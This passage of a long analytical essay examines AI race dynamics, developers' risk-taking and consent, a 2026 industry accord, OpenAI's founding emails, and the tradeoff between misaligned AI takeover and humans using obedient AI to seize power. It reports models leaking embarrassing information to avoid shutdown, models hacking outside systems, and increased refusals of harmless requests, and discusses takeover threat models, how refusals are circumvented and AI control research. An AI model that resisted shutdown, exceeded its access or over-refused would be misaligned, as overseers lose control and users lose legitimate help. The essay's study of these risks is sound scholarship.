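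On the same assumptions, a billionaire who consumes 1,000 times the average would need growth of about 7,000 per cent a year to make the gamble worthwhile. So if the heads of AI companies are taking too much risk, they probably aren't doing it to consume more. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström guesses that glory and ambition drive Amodei more than commercial incentives do. His 2025 paper suggests several other motives at the leading companies, including the beliefs that somebody else will build superintelligence if they don't and that humanity will be safer if they build it first. Someone with that last belief might take large risks for entirely unselfish reasons.

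The critics have a better argument against Jones's simplifying assumption that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. Suppose AI still carries a 1 per cent risk each year, but the average American's consumption grows by only 5 per cent because the owners of AI take the rest. The growth is then worth only five years of consumption for each year of life at risk, but the average American values a year of life at six years of consumption. They should therefore refuse to run the AI at all, whatever γ is. With an equal share of the growth, they should accept at least some risk. How people divide the gains therefore changes how much risk it is reasonable to ask each of them to accept.

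### How age and health change the preferred date

Longer life also dominates the calculations in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom considers only people who are already alive, not the future generations who were central to his earlier work. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that they could expect about 1,400 years if superintelligence held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If r is the risk that superintelligence kills everyone, building it would increase life expectancy when (1 − r) × 1,400 > 40, or when r is below about 97 per cent.

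That figure compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Waiting may be better than either, because safety research could lower the risk in the meantime, although some people would die before the launch. In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, the best wait in years is

t = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk today and k is the rate at which research reduces it. A person's yearly chance of dying is m₀ before a successful launch and m₁ afterwards. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent today and falls by a tenth each year, which makes k about 0.105. People with different life expectancies should then prefer different dates:

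| Years left without superintelligence | Preferred wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12.7 years | 13% |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 10 | 4 months | 48% |
| 5 | None | 50% |

The real disagreement between young and old is probably larger than the formula implies. The formula assumes that a person's chance of dying stays the same every year, so someone with 60 years left has a 19 per cent chance of dying during a 12.7-year wait. For a healthy 20-year-old the true figure is about 1 per cent, so they would lose much less by waiting.

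Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick, poor or unhappy should generally prefer an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date for society as a whole earlier. He also describes how the launch could be delayed endlessly if the people in charge were never very old or very sick. They might always prefer to wait a few more decades, and so might their successors.

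In his more detailed models, the best plan is often to move quickly until AGI is possible, then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest during the pause, because researchers would have the real system to study. The plan requires somebody who is willing to pause when the rewards of AGI are within reach.

Bostrom says that his paper does not cover who would benefit most, but his break-even risk depends on it. Suppose someone has only a 1 per cent chance of receiving the life-extending treatment. If the launch went well, they could expect 0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40 years, or about 54. They should accept a risk of at most 25 per cent, instead of 97 per cent.

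The calculation also omits outcomes worse than death. If AI obeyed a few cruel people, for example, everyone else might spend centuries in servitude. Suppose such a life would be as bad as a good life of 1,400 years would be good. If the risk of extinction were 50 per cent, a 24 per cent chance of servitude would make launching worse than never launching. Bostrom sets aside considerations he calls "arcane", such as aliens and the possibility that people live in a simulation, but tyranny is not arcane. He does mention coups and totalitarian rule as possible results of a badly managed pause.

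When Bostrom posted the paper on LessWrong, a reader objected that it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems and would still encourage people to favour acceleration. People who are alive now also want their children to live and the world to go on. Bostrom answered that he was studying one part of a complicated ethical question and would not endorse the result as his overall view. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it means nobody should use the 97 per cent figure to decide whether to launch.

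### When one developer is enough

If developers prefer different launch dates and any of them can launch alone, the launch happens on the earliest of those dates. This can happen even when every developer cares only about the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who can each start a project that would affect everyone. Each wants to start it only if it would do more good than harm, but may misjudge whether it would. The project goes ahead if even one of them is too optimistic.

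If each person has a probability p of wrongly approving a harmful project, and N people judge it independently, the chance that somebody starts it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In an example from their 2013 working paper, a project's true value is −1, and people's estimates vary around that value with a standard deviation of 1. Each person has a 16 per cent chance of thinking the project worthwhile. The chance that someone starts it is 29 per cent with two people, about 50 per cent with four and 65 per cent with six. Nobody in the example is greedy or careless, and developers who also expected private gains would approve harmful projects more often.

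Real developers read much of the same research, so their mistakes are less independent than the formula assumes, and each added developer probably raises the risk by less than it predicts. Developers could also correct for the problem by demanding stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model with two people, each should go ahead only if they estimate the project's value at more than 0.54. With four people, that threshold rises to 1. Bostrom and his co-authors also suggest that people leave the decision to a legitimate institution, even when they think the institution is wrong.

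*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't clearly support this advice, as Bostrom and his co-authors concede. People who acted against the majority have often turned out to be right. But history is a poor guide to this particular risk, because humanity has survived all its mistakes so far, and nobody would be left to learn from extinction. When a landowner named Thomas Austin released rabbits in Australia for hunting in 1859, their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, but Australians could still learn from the mistake.

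### Risking other people's lives without asking

Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem. Suppose the project in the example would do good, with a true value of 1, but any one of four people could block it. About half the time, at least one would wrongly block it. With eight billion vetoes, nothing that affected the whole world would happen. Häggström accepts that individual consent, which doctors need from their patients, therefore can't work for superintelligence. He thinks developers should still have to get the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

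Häggström's argument is partly about what people owe one another, whatever the chance of disaster. He imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump a gap in an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, including the driver. Even though he shares the risk, the driver should ask the passengers first. Häggström points out that the head of OpenAI has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. He also complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. The omission is odd because the paper compares superintelligence to surgery, and a surgeon who operated on a competent adult against her will would wrong her even if the operation saved her life.

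A disaster that killed everyone would harm everyone equally, but the developers chose to risk it and expected to profit if it didn't happen. Some other people never agreed to the risk and would have gained little or nothing. They have a complaint about how the developers treated them even if no disaster happens, and the mootness argument doesn't address that complaint.

Decker replies in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people put one another at risk all the time. Someone who drives to work may run over a pedestrian, and someone who stops for a chat may pass on the flu. So it can't always be wrong to risk a stranger's life. But most of these risks are tiny, and the people who bear them usually impose similar risks on others and benefit from being able to. Voters can also change traffic laws. The risk from AI is more like the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954 that Nielsen describes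 in *Which Future?* (2026). Its designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout caused serious radiation exposure for more than a thousand people. The designers had a reason to take the risk, but the people downwind hadn't consented to it.

Häggström also discusses the "Faust parameter", Scott Aaronson's term for the highest chance of extinction at which a person would still want AI development to continue. Aaronson put his own at 2 per cent. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Several companies are releasing models, so each could stay within its own limit while their combined risk far exceeded it.

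### What the companies agreed in 2026

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it creates no legally binding rules. The accord refers only vaguely to future laws.

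Gan expects the race to continue because the accord sets no limit on speed. That leaves the most important decision, how fast to go, to the companies that would gain most from speed. Audits could still help if they revealed a serious danger, but someone would need the power to act on the findings.

Basu describes two other events from the same week that bear on the critics' claim. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The critics would predict this, since the people with the most authority accepted a risk that worried others inside the company. But the report doesn't show that the executives accepted it because they had more to gain. Correct warnings are also easier to recognize after something has gone wrong.

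The other event was the leak of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing. The prospectus laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who finds this risk too high can decline to buy the shares, but would still be exposed to it, as would people who were never going to buy any.

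Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". His call for slower development earlier that month invites the suspicion that Lazar and his colleagues voiced in 2023, because a common limit could keep today's leaders ahead. The suspicion is reasonable, but a rule that protects a company's profits can also protect other people's lives. The leading companies might write a rule that restricts newcomers more than themselves, and the best protection against that would be to have someone outside those companies write it.

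The US government's process is not very open either. An executive order of 2 June led to a confidential, voluntary framework for federal review of the most advanced AI systems. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. A government can't claim the public's consent to rules it has kept secret, even if it wants to act for the public.

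### Whether control matters if alignment is too hard

Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the critics that no controller, however careful, could make superintelligence safe with present methods. But somebody still has to decide whether to build it, and the more hopeless alignment is, the more it matters who can refuse. The total risk is the chance that somebody builds superintelligence, b, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if they do, d. If b is 0.8 and d is 0.95, the total risk is 0.76. If replacing a careless developer with a careful one lowered d only to 0.94, the total risk would fall to about 0.75. Giving the decision to people who were half as likely to build would cut it to 0.38.

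To refuse effectively, someone must also be able to stop everyone else from going ahead. Bostrom describes several ways to pause, which require very different amounts of power. The leading developer could use its lead over rivals to take extra precautions. This requires no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up, but he notes that any lead today is only a few months. A government could stop all developers in its country for longer, but it might exempt its armed forces, which could make the work more secretive and increase the risk of a coup. An international ban could last longest, but the system that enforced it might become oppressive, and the ban might never end.

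In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher says the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. He expects gradual progress to make the danger visible in systems that already exist, so governments will no longer have to rely on predictions. If progress speeds up sharply instead, governments may have little time to act once they see the danger.

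### Whether more people in control would mean more caution

Giving more people a say doesn't guarantee that they will choose to slow down. Häggström cites polls suggesting that a silent majority in Western countries wants to slow the race towards superintelligence. In Jones's and Bostrom's models, however, poor, old and sick people have good reasons to accept more risk than comfortable people would, as long as they share in the benefits. A well-informed public might therefore vote to go faster if it trusted that AI would bring cheap medicine and longer lives.

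Governments have often chosen speed in 2026. In February, the White House announced that the United States rejected global governance of AI (*U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In June, nearly three dozen countries signed an American-led declaration that favoured economic growth over strict regulation (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). The National (2026) reported that Anthropic had resisted pressure to remove protections on its technology, and that the White House, which generally prefers deregulation, had taken a regulatory approach to the company. In that dispute, the private company appears to have been more cautious than the elected government.

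These examples weaken the safety argument for taking decisions away from companies, but not the moral argument for consent. Elected governments still have more right than executives to decide for their own citizens. But they have no such right to decide for anyone else, and even a referendum of all Americans would exclude about 95 per cent of the people at risk.

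## How fear of a rival's control speeds development

The people such a vote would leave out also have reason to fear that the winner of the race will use AI to dominate them. If their governments respond by building AI faster, a catastrophe becomes more likely. This gives defenders of the mootness argument a good reply to the critics. The critics want people to pay more attention to who controls AI, but companies and governments already do, and some have concluded that they have to build it first.

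Anyone who makes this reply can no longer claim that control of AI doesn't affect survival. But the reply could still be a reason to talk less about who will win, especially to people who can afford a data centre.

### How OpenAI entered the race

OpenAI's founders told one another that they wanted to keep any single company from controlling AGI. Elon Musk, who provided most of the early money, later sued OpenAI and its head, Sam Altman, and the case made many of the founders' messages public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these messages and others that OpenAI released itself.

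In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. A month later he proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should govern it and decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. Under this plan, everyone would have shared the benefits of a technology that five people controlled.

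OpenAI's founders mainly feared DeepMind, the laboratory Demis Hassabis ran for Google, and that fear affected how fast they spent money. In December 2015 Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, so he asked Musk to approve raises of $100,000 to $200,000 a year for everyone. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, asked how much to offer new researchers. Musk told him to offer more, because otherwise DeepMind would beat them. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

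By 2017 the founders had the same fear about one another. They were planning a company that could raise far more money, and Musk wanted initial control of it. In September Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, told him that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said they shared his worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted so badly to be chief executive. Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

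Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. By then, seven former OpenAI leaders had formed Anthropic. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that all three firms are moving towards stock market listings. OpenAI, which was set up partly to stop one company from controlling AGI, therefore added at least one strong competitor to the race, and people who left it added two more.

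### What the emails don't prove

The messages are good evidence of what the founders said to one another, but weaker evidence of why they acted. Altman was asking a rich man for help in May 2015 and may have given the reason most likely to persuade him. The parties to a lawsuit produced or published most of the messages, with many passages blacked out.

Money also mattered to Brockman and Sutskever. Fortune (2026) quotes private notes from September 2017 in which Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that accepting Musk's terms would ruin both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In their letter to Musk, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had not pushed harder on control partly because they expected their shares to be valuable.

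The court did not settle what anyone's motives were. According to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the judge ruled in January that some of Brockman's notes could be read as showing an intention to deceive Musk about keeping the non-profit, though the blog adds that other readings are possible. In May a jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury did not rule on the merits.

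Altman testified that the founders started OpenAI partly because they didn't think any one person should control AGI, however good their intentions. He also recalled Musk saying control might pass to his children. Altman was a defendant with a lot to lose, so his testimony alone isn't very convincing. The 2017 letter is better evidence because Brockman and Sutskever wrote it long before the lawsuit, criticised themselves in it and risked losing their main funder by sending it.

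The emails show that fear of a rival's control influenced particular decisions, such as what to pay researchers. The evidence here doesn't establish how much sooner AGI will arrive because OpenAI exists, since Google was already spending heavily and someone else might have founded a similar laboratory.

### The case for winning the race

In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news story about China's plan to lead the world in AI, and said China would do whatever it took to obtain their work. Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and a government project at some unknown date.

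Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for such a project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive economic and military advantage. He thought democracies had to stay ahead because China could still build it first, and an authoritarian government with that advantage might make its rule permanent.

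He also had a safety argument. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he thought a country with a large lead could use up part of it on alignment research when the danger was greatest, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. The race model of Armstrong and his co-authors partly supports him, because when teams know each other's capabilities, a leader who is further ahead can take more precautions.

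But the leader has to get that far ahead and then choose to use the lead to work on safety. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that either will happen. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, then intimidate China into accepting its rules or overthrow the Chinese government without intolerable losses. They add that the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern for alignment.

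### How a race could defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the main assumptions behind the case for racing and argues that they make racing a bad idea. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first.

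If both are true, a government that sees its rival getting close should consider an attack. A superintelligence that could disable nuclear weapons would leave other countries defenceless, so they would want to destroy the data centres before anyone finished building it. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader might avoid this:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing and the leader would have no need to hurry.
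- The leader might hide its progress, which would be very hard with a project of that size.
- Its rivals might hold off because they still expected to win, but that would require a close race, with no time to spare for safety.

Spying creates a similar problem, because rivals can keep up with the leader if they can steal its work and have more reason to attack if they can't.

The same assumptions raise the risk of losing control. Slow improvement would give rivals time to catch up, so a decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve extremely fast. Researchers would then have very little time to work out how to control each new system. A system able to defeat any army would also be the worst kind to lose control of. Even if its makers kept control, they might be able to use it to take over their own country.

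This is a strong reply to anyone who holds both assumptions, but it doesn't show that a race would always be a mistake. Katzke and Futerman give no probability for an attack or a loss of control, and a government might accept a modest chance of either. They acknowledge that their argument doesn't apply to a country that wants a general lead in technology and isn't trying to build superintelligence.

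Rendall and his co-authors are less sure that governments would attack. Many officials still see superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might frighten a government just as much. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the two countries could already end up fighting.

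A race could also lead to war by accident. Governments might let AI make more military decisions because people are too slow, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating nuclear launches. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. Even a mistaken belief that AI could find its submarines might lead either side to fire its nuclear weapons early in a crisis for fear of losing them.

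### Whether racing is always the best move

People who favour racing often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. In this kind of game, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with a table of this kind and change it in two steps. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma instead, where each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. These are one country's payoffs, where higher is better:

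| | Neither races | Only this country races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| With the dangers of a race included | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| With doubts about what the winner gets | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the first change because racing weakens several kinds of protection. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous behaviour are much less useful if competitive pressure keeps developers from stopping when a system fails a test. Alignment research can't prevent a war or stop a malicious group from using obedient AI, and racing leaves less time to make the laws and treaties that might.

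They make the second change because being first may not let a country dominate its rivals. It might need to be many generations ahead, and its rivals could steal its models, learn from their outputs or sabotage its data centres.

Even in the table's third row, a country that races does just as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. A government with any doubt about its rival would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but the table can't support that conclusion without their further argument that a country's choice affects what its rival does.

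If the rival would certainly race whenever this country did, racing would be worth 1. If holding back had a probability h of persuading the rival to do the same, it would be worth 3h, making it the better choice when h was above one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold means little, but influence over a rival can change the better choice from racing to holding back.

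In the trust dilemma, holding back can be sensible even without such influence. If h is now the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10h and racing is worth 2h + (1 − h), so holding back is better when h is above one ninth. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. The threshold is this low because mutual restraint is worth 10. If it were worth only 3, each country would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other would hold back.

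Some evidence suggests that China could still be persuaded. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race between governments had begun, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI and researchers still moved between countries. In October 2026 Rendall and his co-authors still found little public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of China racing came almost entirely from people associated with the United States. This evidence isn't decisive, because a secret project might leave few public signs. But if no race has begun, American officials could start one by insisting that it has.

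### If the winner also loses

The mootness argument could slow a race by removing the reason to win it. A government that was sure superintelligence would kill everyone should score every outcome in which anyone builds it as 0, so it would gain nothing by racing, even if it were certain that its rival would race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's tables leave out the possibility that extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival. Including it would strengthen their case against racing.

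Brockman made nearly this argument in January 2018, in reply to a message in which Musk had said that OpenAI was certain to fail against Google. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," Brockman wrote, and he said OpenAI should show that it would rather lose a close race than destroy the world. In the same email he called for custom AI hardware, a massive data centre and about 900 staff by the end of 2020, up from about 40 at the start of 2017.

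In April 2018, OpenAI drafted a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The promise would typically apply once a project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The draft doesn't say who would judge whether a rival qualified. People who feared a dictatorship under Hassabis would have found it hard to apply the promise to DeepMind, the rival they thought most likely to win.

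Governments may also race despite the warning because they don't believe it. Disbelief makes officials less likely to slow their own projects, just as it makes them less likely to attack a rival's data centres. Or they may think the warning applies only to other people's projects. Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was uniquely on course to solve safety, at least broadly, within three years. People who trust only themselves to be careful can join the race because they fear AI, as seems to have happened with OpenAI.

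A government might also accept the danger and still prefer it to defeat. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States could build superintelligence now, with a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If it waits, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, leading either to a loss of control or to Chinese dominance. A government that considers these two outcomes equally bad (an enmity of 1 in the race models) will build, because building carries the lower risk.

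The choice looks different to everyone else. Suppose the Chinese project would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If the United States waited, the chance of losing control would be 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 per cent, and the chance of Chinese dominance would be 18 per cent. If the United States built, the chance of losing control, a disaster for all humanity, would be five times as high, at 10 per cent. Waiting would be better if a loss of control were more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance. So a government could change its decision if it were convinced that extinction is much worse than defeat, even if it didn't believe disaster was certain.

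### Making control more secure

Concern about who controls AI speeds up development when people expect somebody to gain control over them and don't trust promises to the contrary. Musk told his co-founders in 2017 that his control would shrink quickly, to about a quarter of the votes on a board of 16. Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract saying his control was temporary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). The others wanted a firm guarantee that no one person would end up with absolute control. A contract might not have kept the group together, since they also disagreed about shares and job titles, but it would have dealt with the fear the others described in their letter.

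Countries need similar guarantees, but no court can enforce them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think an attack is especially plausible when a government can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. One proposal is to threaten to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. They think this might gain time, but a government that could no longer sabotage a well-defended project might resort to missiles.

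Katzke and Futerman prefer a treaty against developing superintelligence, with inspections to check that both sides comply. Arms treaties often fail because inspectors who can see enough to detect cheating can also see military secrets. A ban on superintelligence might be easier to verify than most arms treaties, because building it with current methods would take enormous data centres that other countries could spot without sending anyone inside. That could change if better algorithms eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, or if developers learn to spread the work over many sites.

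Countries could start by sharing safety research, which doesn't require them to trust each other much. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want the Soviets to lose control of their weapons. Rendall and his co-authors think the same reasoning applies to alignment. But a country that learned to control superintelligence could still use it to rule others, so sharing research would make the race safer but wouldn't remove the main reason to win it.

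A treaty would have the same weakness if it only postponed the contest. Governments that expected one country to take control when the ban ended would have a reason to prepare in secret while it lasted. They would feel safer if the treaty also specified who could lift the ban and gave each of them a share in controlling any AI built afterwards. Yudkowsky designed his 2004 proposal partly to leave nobody with a motive to fight over an AI's goals. A government confident that no rival could use AI to rule it would have much less reason to hurry, however much it cared about who was in charge.

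## How AI aligned to a narrow group could disempower everyone else

A government that races because it fears a rival's AI is usually afraid that the AI will do exactly what the rival wants. An AI aligned in this way might let a few people rule everyone else. Critics of the mootness argument therefore say that solving alignment could cause the disempowerment it was supposed to prevent.

Bostrom's broad definition of existential catastrophe, from *Existential Risks* (2002), already allowed for a narrow group disempowering everyone else. *Existential risk*, by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) likewise includes a civilisation that survives but can never escape a terrible form of society.

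A tyranny is an existential catastrophe only if nothing can end it. Most tyrannies don't meet that standard, because dictators grow old, lose wars and fall out with their generals. Whether a tyranny backed by AI would meet it depends largely on whether AI could remove the things that have ended tyrannies before.

### The alignment dilemma

Friederich (2023), in *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, argued that AGI could be catastrophic even if it always tried to do what its operators wanted. He wrote that people with a monopoly or near-monopoly on such systems might have power "far superior to that provided by any technology today".

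*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) combines this with the usual case for fearing misaligned AI. Misaligned AGI may disempower humanity to pursue its own goals, but the people an aligned AGI obeys could use it to do the same. They might take control in secret, or manipulate whole populations into accepting them as leaders. If many people had such a system, any one of them could try to take power this way.

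A would-be dictator needs an obedient AI, because he can't carry out a long plan with a system that drops it halfway through to pursue something else. Misalignment would therefore protect people from him, but it would also expose them to the risk of being disempowered by the AI itself.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider several ways out of this dilemma. One is to doubt, as Thorstad does, that misaligned AGI would try to take over. Sharadin argues that extreme power usually helps an agent achieve its goals little more than moderate power does, and that trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these drawbacks would be small for a system far more capable than its opponents. They also expect developers to build AI with open-ended goals, which they and Bales think would make disempowerment more plausible.

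AGI might instead run on a collection of habits learned in training, without consistently pursuing any single goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a system unable to plan would hardly count as AGI, and that one able to plan would work out that power is useful. Training could also instill a habit of grabbing power, since it selects habits that work and grabbing power often does.

They add that misaligned AGI would be alarming even if all these arguments about power failed. Suppose superintelligent aliens were on their way to Earth and could enslave or kill everyone. People wouldn't feel safe just because nobody had a sound theory of what aliens want. This comparison is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a takeover is likely. They accept that some misaligned systems, such as those with limited goals, might be much less dangerous.

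They also find a gap in Friederich's half of the argument. He reasoned that aligned AGI is dangerous by definition because it does whatever its operators want, but developers could align an AI to a much larger group. If its goals reflected the interests of every being that matters morally, nobody would be left out. Yudkowsky's CEV was an attempt at something like this.

Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned well enough not to seize power for itself, but not obedient enough to seize it for somebody else. Another system might be too unreliable to trust, but still obey long enough to carry out one disastrous order.

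It also matters whether an AI adopts its owner's new goals when they change. If it does, it would be useful to somebody planning to seize power over several years. An AI that kept the goals its owner had during training would be harder to use in this way, but it would become misaligned once the owner wanted something else.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think better alignment tends to make AI takeover less likely and human takeover more likely. They conclude that this is a tradeoff, not a strict dilemma, and that only evidence can show how much the risk of human takeover rises as the risk of AI takeover falls.

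### Why the tradeoff doesn't make alignment a mistake

A small calculation shows what the tradeoff implies. Let a be the chance that AGI is aligned, t the chance of an AI takeover if it isn't, and m the chance that somebody uses it to take over if it is. The chance of one or the other is

(1 − a)t + am

Suppose t is 0.8 and m is 0.2:

| Chance of alignment (a) | AI takeover | Human takeover | Either |
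|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 2% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 18% | 26% |

Better alignment reduces the total danger whenever m is smaller than t, leaving aside which kind of takeover would be worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also say that alignment techniques may be worth using even if they always make misuse more likely. But as alignment improves, more of the remaining danger comes from people. Halving m would lower the total by one percentage point in the top row and by nine in the bottom row.

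Yudkowsky and Soares would put the chance that a superintelligence built with present methods obeys its developers close to zero. On that view, humans using superintelligence to take over is a minor worry. But a group might not need superintelligence to take over a country, and training that would fail on a superintelligence might still make a weaker system obedient enough for a coup.

The two dangers also overlap. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with weapons and secrets, and couldn't safely ask many people to supervise it. If the AI had goals of its own, it would be well placed to take power from that person.

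### Which alignment techniques make misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look at how developers align language models in practice. The most common approach is learning from feedback, in which people or another AI system judge a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Companies usually aim for a model that is helpful, honest and harmless. Training for harmlessness makes the model refuse dangerous requests, but training for helpfulness and honesty makes it more useful to anyone who gets past the refusals. Users keep finding ways around the refusals, and a little further training can remove them.

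In constitutional AI, a version of this method, a model supplies the feedback by applying written principles. Its developers acknowledged in 2022 that the method would make it "easier to train pernicious systems". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have the same worry about representation engineering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. Researchers can use it to make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power, or to make it less honest or more inclined to seek power.

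The techniques someone can use to control a model depend on their access to it. Anyone with an account can try to trick a chatbot, but retraining it takes the company's permission or a copy of the model, and changing its internal activity usually takes a copy. A company's own staff therefore have the most ways to misuse its systems. If the company publishes a model or someone steals it, outsiders gain nearly the same control over it.

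Other kinds of safety work are less directly connected to misuse. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when it receives unusual or hostile inputs. If it succeeded, users could no longer talk a model out of its refusals. AI control research looks for ways to stay safe even if a system works against its operators. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think both could reduce the tradeoff, although a perfectly robust system would be hard to correct if its makers had chosen its goals badly.

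Safety researchers often want AI to be correctable, so that people can fix mistakes in its goals. But anybody who can correct an AI's goals can also replace them with worse ones. An AI that resisted all such changes would be safer if a dictator got hold of it, but more dangerous if it were misaligned. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest investigating whether developers could build in some of this resistance to prevent misuse without greatly increasing the risk of AI takeover. They think a very capable agent with the goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed, but few customers want an assistant that resists them.

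They call their assessment "necessarily speculative", and later evidence suggests that the tradeoff is avoidable in some cases. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) trained small add-ons for several language models on stories and advice that reflected the principles Anthropic uses for its Claude models. The add-ons made the models harder to trick into giving harmful answers and less likely to misbehave on their own, for example by leaking embarrassing information to avoid being shut down. The downsides were moderate, and included more refusals of harmless requests. One method therefore reduced both dangers, though only in small models and artificial tests.

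But it did so for users. Whoever runs the model can turn the protection up or down, so it offers little defence against the owner.

### Ruling without other people's cooperation

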